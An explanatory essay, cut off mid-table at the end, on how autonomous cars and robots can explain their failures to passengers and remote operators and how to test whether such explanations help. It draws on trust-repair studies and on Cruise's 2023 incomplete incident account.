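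A display can highlight the objects the car has detected without using words. In the 2023 on-road tests, Kim and colleagues found that showing passengers what the car perceived, with no reasons for its actions, improved their reported trust, sense of safety and situation awareness without adding to their mental burden. This could work well for a false stop, because a box drawn around empty road shows the mistake. But boxes also draw attention away from anything the car has failed to detect, and few people would notice that a cyclist has no box.

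| Channel | What it interrupts | What it suits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Conversation, calls and music | An urgent instruction, or a reason for someone looking elsewhere | No significant gain in trust over text in Avgousti's experiment |
| Text | Looking at the road, a phone or a book | A reason that people can read again later | Monsaingeon and colleagues' drivers learned more about the car's limits from a long text but steered no better |
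| Icon or colour | A glance, or less if people notice it from the corner of an eye | The car's state, such as "stopping" | The same drivers steered better in fog with a coloured cloud, though sounds and vibration may have helped |
| Highlighted object | Attention to everything without a highlight | What the car has detected | Better reported awareness without extra burden in Kim and colleagues' on-road tests |
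| Vibration | Touch, but neither eyes nor ears | An alert with no reason attached | Monsaingeon and colleagues tested it only together with other signals |

A car can combine several of these channels. In a takeover, the wheel could vibrate while a voice gives the instruction, and the reason for the takeover could appear as text once the driver has control. Urgent messages should use more than one channel because some people can't hear speech or see a screen.

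The best channel also depends on the task. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, varied what an AI racing coach explained to drivers and how it presented the information, and concluded that both should fit the task and the learner's mental limits. But unlike a racing pupil, who is trying to learn, a passenger in a stopped car mostly wants to know what will happen next.

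### Signs that someone needs an explanation

People give unreliable answers when asked whether they want an explanation. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) describe a "why-not mentality" in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, in which people accept any explanation that seems to have no downside. Open-ended questions require people to imagine needs they may never have had.

The researchers therefore looked for signs that software could detect. They asked 66 people to recall moments when everyday software had confused them, and what they had done and felt. From the answers, they identified 17 signs in people's behaviour (such as going back and forth between screens), eight events in the software, and 14 emotions or physical reactions.

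Some signs become meaningful only when they recur. Someone who mistypes a password probably needs help only after getting it wrong several times. In a stopped car, a single glance at the road is weak evidence of confusion, but two attempts to open the door suggest that the passenger doesn't know what is happening. Nobody in this survey was in a car, so designers would have to check which signs also apply there.

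The evidence is mixed on whether bodily signals can show when someone needs an explanation. Deters and colleagues report that their earlier attempt to detect this need from measurements such as skin conductance wasn't reliable enough to use. In *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues recorded passengers' pulse, skin conductance and posture, and found that the body's responses and the car's movements were the most useful predictors of requests for explanations. Their model is preliminary. Designers could start with the car's movements, since passengers asked mostly about stops and slowdowns, and tracking these requires no sensors on anyone's body.

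An interface can also adapt to the user's experience. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a separate list of expected actions for each person, so that a newcomer gets explanations that a regular user no longer needs. The lists would need resetting after a software update that changes how the car behaves. Temperament may matter too. Shen and colleagues found that people they classed as aggressive drivers rated explanations 18% less necessary than cautious drivers did. That doesn't prove aggressive drivers need fewer explanations, since overconfident people may be the least likely to want a warning.

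### An adaptive controller, step by step

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that estimates a person's trust and workload and adjusts how much information they see. It was tested in an online game in which people searched 15 buildings, on average half of which contained gunmen. A robot scouted each building and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. Searching took seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light, but anyone wearing light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds.

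The robot's report came in three levels of detail. The lowest had only the robot's finding and recommendation, the middle added a bar showing the danger level, and the highest also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to choose actions when the important facts are hidden. It has four main parts:

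- **States:** the person's trust is high or low, and so is their workload, which makes four combinations.
- **Observations:** whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to decide.
- **Inputs:** the robot's recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and the level of detail. The controller can change only the level of detail.
- **Objective:** to lose as little time as possible through bad decisions and slow ones.

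A designer sets the balance between accuracy and speed with a weight, ζ, between 0 and 1:

Reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Both rewards are negative numbers of seconds. For each building, the controller then works in four steps:

1. It predicts the person's current trust and workload from its previous estimate, using patterns it learned from 196 earlier players.
2. It estimates the long-run reward of each level of detail, giving more weight to the likelier states.
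3. It shows the level with the highest expected reward.
4. It observes the person's decision and response time, then updates its estimate.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the set of inputs, o is what the controller observed, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′. The sum runs over all the old states.

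The learned numbers show how strongly the controller reacts. It starts with an 87% probability that trust is high. It expects a trusting person to reject a recommendation 2.1% of the time and a distrusting one 99.7% of the time. Leaving aside any change in trust between buildings, the probability of high trust after one rejection is:

(0.871 × 0.0213) ÷ (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 13%

A single rejection therefore cuts the estimate from 87% to 13%. "Trust" in this model means little more than agreeing with the robot. A player who rejected a recommendation because a gunman was visible in the thermal images would look distrustful, despite having used the report well.

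The controller does have one feature that designers might not expect, which is that it can show more detail to people who trust the robot. When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance that it has missed gunmen. The average search times are then:

Light armour: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

Heavy armour: 7 seconds

Following this recommendation without further information loses two seconds on average. When ζ was 0.91 or 0.95, the controller showed the thermal images to people who very probably trusted the robot, so that they could catch the robot's mistakes. At 0.5, it never showed the images because they took too long to study.

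The researchers tested the controller on 197 more people. Always showing the images led to the best decisions but slowed people down. The adaptive versions ranked between the highest and lowest levels of detail on both decision quality and speed. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with a constant middle level, but more slowly. The controller lets a designer choose a balance between accuracy and speed, but these results don't establish that it works better than a well-chosen fixed display.

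A similar controller could run on a remote assistant's screen, which could record whether the assistant accepts the car's suggestion and how long the decision takes. The controller would need new training data, because a wrong answer in traffic can have far worse consequences than losing 20 seconds.

### When the interface guesses wrong

An adaptive interface can respond wrongly to a slow answer, which may come from an overloaded assistant or from a careful one checking a difficult scene. If the interface removes detail to reduce the load, the careful assistant loses evidence they were using. Removing detail doesn't always help overloaded people either. In Akash and colleagues' model, the middle level of detail was more likely than the lowest to relieve a high workload, perhaps because the lowest left people confused.

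Privacy is a serious concern, especially if the interface relies on cameras and body sensors. Kim and colleagues released raw video only of *TimelyTale* participants who agreed to it, and otherwise shared body and face positions or images that didn't identify anyone. Unlike those participants, someone taking a taxi home hasn't volunteered for research. A robotaxi company would have to justify collecting a passenger's pulse to predict a question that the car's braking might also predict. It could also process any signals inside the car and delete them after the ride.

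The adaptation can itself cause automation surprise. If a screen that usually gives reasons suddenly shows none, an assistant can't tell whether there is nothing to report or the software has classified them as too busy. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their controller didn't account for how changes in the level of detail affected people. It sometimes changed the level rapidly, but they had trained it on people who saw a constant level.

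A safer design keeps the essential message in the same place and form, and adapts only the extra detail. It also shows when it has hidden some of that detail, and lets people choose a fixed level.

### Letting people ask

Conversation avoids some of this guesswork because the person chooses when and what to ask. *Explainability in Automated Driving* proposes using AI models that handle both language and images to generate explanations suited to a person's expertise and the urgency of the situation. These models could also answer a passenger who asks why the car has stopped.

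Language models tend to accept false assumptions in questions, so the software should check a question such as "Which pedestrian did the car stop for?" against the car's logs before answering. If the logs show no pedestrian, it could say, "The car didn't stop for a pedestrian. The camera software reported an object, and the cause isn't confirmed." If the passenger then asks whether it will happen again, the software should base its answer on what engineers have established about the fault, or admit that nobody knows yet.

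A conversation also takes attention, so it should stop when a takeover begins and resume only when the driver has control. It can't replace automatic warnings, because the people who most need a warning may never ask.

People may also want to give the car information. In Avgousti's experiment, some drives included buttons for informing the car or intervening. People who liked the buttons trusted the car significantly more, but they may have liked the buttons because they already trusted the car. During a false stop, a button for reporting that the lane looks clear could give a remote assistant useful evidence, as long as the passenger understands that the report alone won't make the car move.

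## Account for the failure afterwards

Once the car is moving again, nobody has to take in an explanation within seconds. An explanation can then help someone fix the fault or help people decide how far to rely on the system in future, but these purposes call for different facts. "Wipe the front camera" may get a car going again, but it doesn't help the passenger judge how often the problem will recur. An apology may persuade the passenger to ride again even though the fault remains.

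### Helping someone fix the fault

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what people without technical training need to know to help a stuck robot. They showed 70 people animations in which a simulated robot tried to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and failed for one of six reasons. Participants picked the cause and the remedy for six failures without any explanation, then did the same for twelve more with either one of four kinds of explanation or none.

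Suppose the object was hidden behind something else. The simplest explanation was that the robot couldn't find it. A second version added the reason, that the object was hidden from view. A third instead added the robot's last successful action, scanning the objects in front of it. The fullest version included both details.

People's diagnoses improved more when the explanation gave the reason for the failure as well as the failed action. People who were told the last successful step also improved more than those who got no explanation, probably because it narrowed down where the failure happened. The researchers concluded that the fullest explanation suited non-experts best, especially for faults hidden inside the robot. But each group had only 13 to 15 people, and some of the improvement came from practice, since everyone received a score after each answer.

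Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation. In a second study, with 41 people, its explanations helped about as much as the handwritten ones. But the network only had to choose among the same six causes, and the researchers left unknown errors to future work. Edge cases are often unknown errors, with causes that no one has listed in advance.

*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea again with a real robot that filled a shelf alongside 55 people. When it couldn't pick up an object in the first round, even the shortest explanation was enough for everyone who heard it to help. When it couldn't reach the right shelf, only 18% of people put the object in the correct place after the shortest explanation, compared with 61% after the fullest. Many of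 the others may have used the wrong shelf because they didn't realise that reach was the problem.

More detail didn't always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, 82% of people succeeded with the shortest explanation, 55% with the middle one and 97% with the fullest. The fullest explanation also came with a more specific request. When the robot couldn't reach the shelf, the robot giving the fullest explanation asked people to put the object there, while the robot giving the middle one only asked them to place the object. The clearer request may have helped as much as the account of the cause. Satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly, so people who put the object on the wrong shelf were apparently no less satisfied.

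By the fourth round, people who had heard one full explanation followed by short ones solved 64% of the shelf failures, while those who had heard only short ones were still solving 18%. These figures are rough because each group had 11 people, but they suggest that a robot can explain a recurring fault fully the first time and briefly after that.

All this assumes that the robot can identify what went wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a language model that draws its explanations from the robot's software modules. In one set of tests, it correctly explained every failure to locate an object and about 79% of errors in the robot's record of the task state. A model that worked from images alone did considerably worse. Nobody has yet tested whether these explanations help users.

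The cause may also be invisible to a camera. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated thousands of failures with known causes. When an object slipped from the robot's grip, a simple program used force-sensor readings to tell whether the grip was weak, the object heavy or the surface slippery, and was right 99% of the time. No program that used only camera images was right more than 55% of the time. A person watching through the robot's camera may have the same difficulty, though the study didn't test people. Remote staff diagnosing a fault may therefore need the sensor readings as well as the video.

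Pathak and Krishna also tested six AI models that handle images and text. Given only images, none did better than always guessing the most common cause, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Some models usually answered that the cause couldn't be determined, but this apparent caution sometimes depended on the order of the options. Moving that option from the end of the list to the beginning cut such answers from at least 78% to at most 6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type in which the researchers tested the change. Four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause once they received the force data as text.

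A robot with a doubtful diagnosis can ask a person instead. In Pathak and Krishna's example, the right repair costs one unit of time, while a wrong one costs ten more because someone has to undo it. A question costs three units, and the person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the average costs are:

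Act: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

Ask: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The expected penalties for asking and acting are equal when p, the robot's chance of being right, is about 59%. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the penalty is 5.4 units for asking and 7 for acting. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because the penalty is 3 units instead of 4.8. If the penalty for a question were ten units, the robot should never ask. The AI models asked questions at about the same rate whatever the penalty, so a designer should base the decision on how accurate the robot has been in tests and ignore the confidence it reports. A true edge case may have no such test record, which is a reason to ask.

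### Helping someone decide whether to rely on it again

A person who can't fix the fault still has to decide what to make of it. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help. Half the players saw the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. The robot came 30 seconds later in both versions, and the rest of the game was the same.

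| Average trust, out of 10 | "I'm busy" | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason barely reduced the initial loss of trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Without a reason, about half of the lost trust returned, presumably because the robot went on to help.

The results of a longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, are less impressive. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 among players who got no reason, and by 5.79 among those who did. Two falls of nearly the same size are poor evidence that the groups differed, even though, as Webb and colleagues point out, only the first was statistically significant. The robot was also working properly and had refused for a good reason, so players who learned the reason were right to trust it again, whereas a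 car that stops for tar has made a mistake.

Tabatabaei and colleagues studied real faults in their puzzle experiment and varied how much the robot seemed to know about its mistakes. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it apologised, admitted that "something might have gone wrong" and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. At other times it named the mistake and apologised, and it also corrected the mistake if it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up.

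People trusted the robot more if it acknowledged a misplaced piece or a failed grasp. A vague admission did nearly as well as a full account, and the difference wasn't significant. This is encouraging for edge cases, where a vague admission may be all the system can honestly give. Some participants enjoyed being asked to help, but others thought the robot was passing its job on to them.

When the robot only froze for 15 seconds, acknowledging the pause made no significant difference. Many people had assumed the robot was thinking. A car probably doesn't need to apologise for every hesitation at a junction, though it probably should after a long stop in a live lane.

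An apology that doesn't explain the cause can also raise trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. After failing, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the fetching task, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the loss. In the counting task, the recovery was 38%.

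Every participant received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without it. After the apology in the fetching task, people rated the robot's warmth in the high 70s, higher than at the start, but its competence only in the low 60s. They seem to have liked the robot more without forgetting that it had failed, which is fairly sensible because the apology gave no evidence about how the next attempt would go.

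The effect wears off if the failures continue. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. The study had 240 participants, according to *Robot* (2023), a press release from the University of Michigan School of Information. After three mistakes, no strategy had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises restored the belief that it meant well, but not the belief that it was capable or had integrity.

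Esterwood and Robert treat this as a limit that better strategies might overcome. But the participants could equally have been showing good judgement, since a robot that has just failed three times will probably fail again. The robot in Violette and colleagues' betting experiment regained people's confidence by succeeding, which is better evidence than anything it could have told them. Most of these experiments measured how much trust rose, not whether people had learned to predict the robot's next failure.

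### The temptation to blame the road

A company that chose its explanations by how much trust they restored might choose false ones. Webb and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot didn't follow a person's directions and then gave one of three explanations or none. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, ahead of admitting a lack of ability, and admitting a lack of integrity did worst. That result doesn't depend on the outside circumstances being real.

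Other studies suggest that admitting fault helps preserve trust, or at least that denying it does not. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments in which a robot that apologised and accepted the blame kept more trust than one that denied it, and in which denial was sometimes worse than silence. Denials also came last in Esterwood and Robert's study. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found that denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did. But a person who watched the robot fail can easily tell that a denial is false. Blaming the road admits the failure and changes only the stated cause, which a passenger can seldom check.

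A company may also be tempted to describe a decision as a mistake. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated military mission in which a partner led the participant into danger. If the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, its perceived ability, goodwill and integrity all recovered. If it explained that it had knowingly taken the faster and riskier route, only its perceived ability recovered. It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human.

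People have good reason to react this way, because a deliberate policy will produce the same result next time. Many failures of autonomous cars involve such policies. Waymo chose the rule for when a car should ask for confirmation at a dark traffic light, and that rule helped cause the backlog during the December 2025 power cut. An account that mentioned only the power cut would have been true but would have left out the part that Waymo could change.

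The tar example has the same problem. "The car stopped because of fresh tar" helps a passenger predict the next stop, but it makes the road crew sound responsible. "The camera software mistook fresh tar for an object" is just as useful for prediction and makes clear that the software was at fault.

*WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than when it failed after a simpler kind of trust repair. A company should therefore be fairly sure a software fix will work before promising it to passengers by next month.

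### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the recall notice Cruise filed with NHTSA the next month, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was.

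Cruise's first public statement said that another driver had hit the woman and that its own car had braked hard to reduce the impact. This was true, but the statement left out that the car had then dragged her. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that senior staff knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash and that the company kept giving journalists the incomplete version. Staff tried to show regulators the full video but didn't point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it.

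The omitted fact, that the car had dragged the woman, was the one regulators most needed. They could learn little about Cruise's software from the first impact, since a careful human driver might have hit her too. But the dragging exposed a fault in the whole fleet, and Cruise eventually recalled 950 cars to correct it. Blaming the other driver was misleading because it accurately explained only the first few seconds of the incident.

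The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission. In a consent order with NHTSA, it agreed to a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that omitted the dragging. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. These sums were small for a company of its size, but the suspension took its driverless cars off California's roads.

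### Waymo's strandings and recall

Waymo cars became stranded in July 2026 and again in November, and California restricted the company's freeway driving. This was much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Like the operator who checks the car only on fresh tar, California intervened only in the conditions where people had reason to doubt the system. A regulator can impose such a narrow restriction only if it knows where the problem lies and believes the company's reports. If it doubts those reports, it has little choice but to restrict everything.

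In its November recall, Waymo identified closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections as places where its cars have trouble. This list is useful to passengers and traffic police, who can recognise both, but Waymo also has to explain why the cars fail there, because the public can't work that out from the list. If the cars fail at both because they handle temporary instructions badly, they may also have trouble with a flagger at a roadworks site or a steward outside a stadium. If the two problems have separate causes, fixing one won't help with the other.

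### The parts of a sound account

A good account covers what happened, what caused it, how sure the company is, where else the failure could occur, and what has changed since. The table compares Cruise's first public statement with an account a company might give of a hypothetical false stop on tar.

| Part | Cruise's first statement | The false stop on tar |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The collision and the braking, but not the dragging | The car blocked a clear lane for six minutes, and a cyclist had to swerve round it |
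| Cause | Another driver | The camera software reported an object where there was only fresh tar |
| How sure | Not covered | In replays the car stopped every time with the tar in the scene, and never after engineers edited it out |
| Where else | Not covered | Other fresh tar. Shadows and wet roads caused no stops in tests. Nobody has tested oil spills |
| What has changed | Not covered | Cars now avoid two newly laid streets. The software is still the same |

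The account of the failure should come from the logs, include the harm and continue until the incident is over, unlike Cruise's account, which stopped too early.

A company rarely knows the cause of a failure on the first day. It can still publish what it has confirmed from the logs, list what it doesn't know and give a date for the next update. If its first explanation turns out to be wrong, it should send the correction to everyone who received the original, including passengers who may now distrust the wrong thing because of it.

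Estimating where else the failure could occur is the hardest part of the account and the part most easily left out. Cruise's recall notice estimated that, without the repair, a similar response with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That tenfold range is wide, but regulators can work with it. At Waymo's present rate of over four million miles a week, a fault that rare would occur between once every two and a half weeks and once every six months.

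The last part should distinguish a workaround from a repair. Avoiding two streets protects passengers from the tar that engineers know about, but the car will make the same mistake wherever a road crew lays fresh tar next. An operator who has learned to check the car on fresh tar should keep doing so until the company has changed the software and shown that the car keeps driving when it meets tar that wasn't used to develop the fix.

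## Test whether the explanation helped

A company can check a software repair by driving the car over fresh tar again. Checking an explanation is harder because the company has to find out what a person understood and did. The quickest method is to ask people whether the explanation helped, but they are often wrong.

### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's behaviour. Only two clearly helped, each in only some of the tests. People's ratings of an explanation's quality didn't predict how much it helped.

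People can be satisfied even with a placebic explanation, which has no content, such as "The car stopped because it needed to stop." *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that people doing a task about Social Security reported being satisfied with placebic explanations, and that satisfaction was only weakly related to test scores.

Trust ratings are also a poor test of whether an explanation helped. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which how explainable people found a system correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people with more trust were better at taking good advice but worse at resisting bad advice, so a rise in trust could lead to better or worse decisions. Ratings can still show that a message annoys people, who may then ignore it.

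### Testing what people understand

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests people in the middle of a task. For a remote assistant, it could work like this:

1. Researchers list what the assistant needs to perceive, understand and predict, and write questions about each.
2. They run a simulated request for help, then freeze it without warning and blank the screens.
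3. They ask, for example, where the cyclist is, why the car stopped, and what it will do if the assistant clears it to go.
4. They compare the answers with the simulator's record and score each level separately.
5. They resume the simulation and freeze it again at another unpredictable moment.

Separate scores are useful because an assistant may know where the cyclist is without realising that the car will pull out in front of them. The blank screen stops people from looking up the answers, but it also makes SAGAT partly a memory test, so an assistant who knows where to look for the cyclist may work well and still score badly.

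Counterfactual prediction questions test whether people have learned when the car will fail. After explaining a false stop on tar, researchers might ask whether the car would also have stopped for a wet patch. Engineers can find the right answer by running the software on the altered scene. People have to answer without seeing an explanation of the new scene, because that explanation could give the answer away. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes earlier studies of text and image models in which explanations did not clearly improve such predictions.

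The scoring has to account for people who can predict well without understanding the car. If the car stops in eight scenes out of ten, someone who always predicts a stop scores 80%. Averaging that person's scores on the stops (100%) and the other scenes (0%) gives 50%, the same as guessing at random.

### Measuring effort

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs to give each a weight, but many researchers skip this step and average the ratings.

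That average can hide an increase in mental demand. If an explanation raises mental demand from 40 to 70 and lowers frustration from 60 to 30, the overall score stays the same, but the assistant has less attention left for the cyclist. People also rate the task after finishing it, so ten seconds of overload may barely affect their rating of a half-hour drive. A low score can also be a bad sign, as it may have been for the high-trust drivers who missed pedestrians.

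A second task measures workload during the event. In one standard version, drivers feel a small vibration on the shoulder every three to five seconds and press a button each time. If they respond more slowly or miss more vibrations while a message is on the screen, the message is taking up attention. Researchers must measure the driving too, because a driver can keep up with the button by neglecting the road. The signal should use a different sense from the explanation. A spoken message could drown out a tone, for example, and the driver would seem overloaded when they just hadn't heard it.

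### Measuring what people do

The easiest measure of a takeover is how quickly the driver takes control, but faster isn't always better. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane has done worse than one who takes three seconds, checks the mirror and brakes smoothly. Researchers should also record how close the car came to a collision, how sharply the driver braked and steered, and whether they looked around first. They should count drivers who took over when they didn't need to and drivers who never took over, since an average takeover time leaves out the second group.

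When people accept or reject a system's suggestions, researchers need two separate rates:

Over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

Under-reliance = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

An explanation can lower one rate and raise the other, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews or answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice was useful. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone.

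Adding explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions. On the book reviews it raised accuracy by 5%, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were easier to spot.

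Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
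|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |

People did better overall because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was usually right. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of its advice. The separate verdicts made people significantly less likely to reject wrong advice, while the explanations had no significant effect on how often they rejected it.

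Seeing the two verdicts made people more likely to accept the advice when the verdicts agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. This is a reason to doubt messages such as "Camera reports object, radar reports none", which are useful only if people act on the disagreement. However, the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed, so ignoring a disagreement did no harm. A conflict between a car's sensors may be much better evidence of a mistake.

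Across many studies, explanations seem to add little to accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled comparisons involving 7,706 people and found that adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. That would put the average person with an explanation ahead of about 54% of people without one. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag covered only classification tasks, so explanations could be more useful for taking over a car or helping a stuck robot.

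### Getting people to check

One way to reduce over-reliance is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to find the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal and replace it. A simulated AI misidentified this ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

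When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing function. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

They also made the system seem more complex, with an average rating of 2.95 out of 5, up from 2.64. People liked and trusted these versions slightly less, though neither difference was significant. Across the experiment, people who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose the most popular design could easily choose a dangerous one. Ratings of the task's difficulty were almost identical, which suggests either that the extra effort was small or that the question didn't measure it well.

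*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Nobody could wait 30 seconds during a takeover, and waiting on every request would have lengthened the queue during San Francisco's blackout. A remote assistant could instead use the live video to judge whether the lane is clear before seeing the car's explanation.

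Another option is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI that usually picked the right exit. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but not in the smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because following them took too much effort. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze also reduced over-reliance compared with a bonus of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude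 that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

These explanations always exposed the mistake. A driving model's stated reason may not, but a box drawn on live video around the object it supposedly detected could.

For an explanation to help, people may also need to find out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still,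 it would be easy to try telling remote assistants what happened after they cleared a car to go.

### Designing a sound trial

Suppose a company wants to test the explanations its cars generate, such as "Camera software mistook fresh tar for an object." It should first finalise the explanation software and choose its main measure, so that nobody can adjust either to suit the results. Someone outside the design team should then draw failures at random from the logs, because the designers may favour failures that their explanations handle well.

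The control group should get a message of the same length that gives no reason, such as "The car has now stopped on Mill Street." Otherwise, any improvement might come from people being more attentive when text appears. Kenny and colleagues used a similar control. A third group with no message would show whether having to read any message does harm.

The trial should test surprising and ordinary events separately, because ordinary ones are so much more common. Imagine that one event in 1,000 is surprising, and that an explanation prevents errors in 20% of surprising events but causes them in 0.1% of ordinary ones. In a million events:

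Errors prevented: 1,000 × 20% = 200

Errors caused: 999,000 × 0.1% = 999

The explanation could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more serious, but a trial with only surprising events would not show what happens in the other 999 cases.

### How many people to test

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

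Here d is the expected difference between the groups, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power).

For d = 0.61: 15.7 ÷ 0.372 ≈ 42.2, or about 43 people per group

For d = 0.30: 15.7 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 174 people per group

The Concept-Wrapper Network achieved an effect of 0.61 on predictions about surprising events. But the confidence interval went down to about 0.20, and detecting an effect that small would require about 390 people per group. Detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09 would require more than 1,900 per group.

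Detecting harm takes as many people as detecting a benefit. A study of about 100 people, like Kenny and colleagues' test, would miss a harmful effect of 0.30 about seven times in ten. Finding no significant harm in ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is harmless.

The number of failures each person sees also matters. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, each person judged 16 cars, and the AI was wrong about four on average. The researchers therefore had much less data on how people handled wrong advice than right advice.

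### How to read the results

In this invented trial, each group of operators responds to 1,000 suggestions from a car, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

| | Control message | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Right decisions | 780 (78%) | 850 (85%) |
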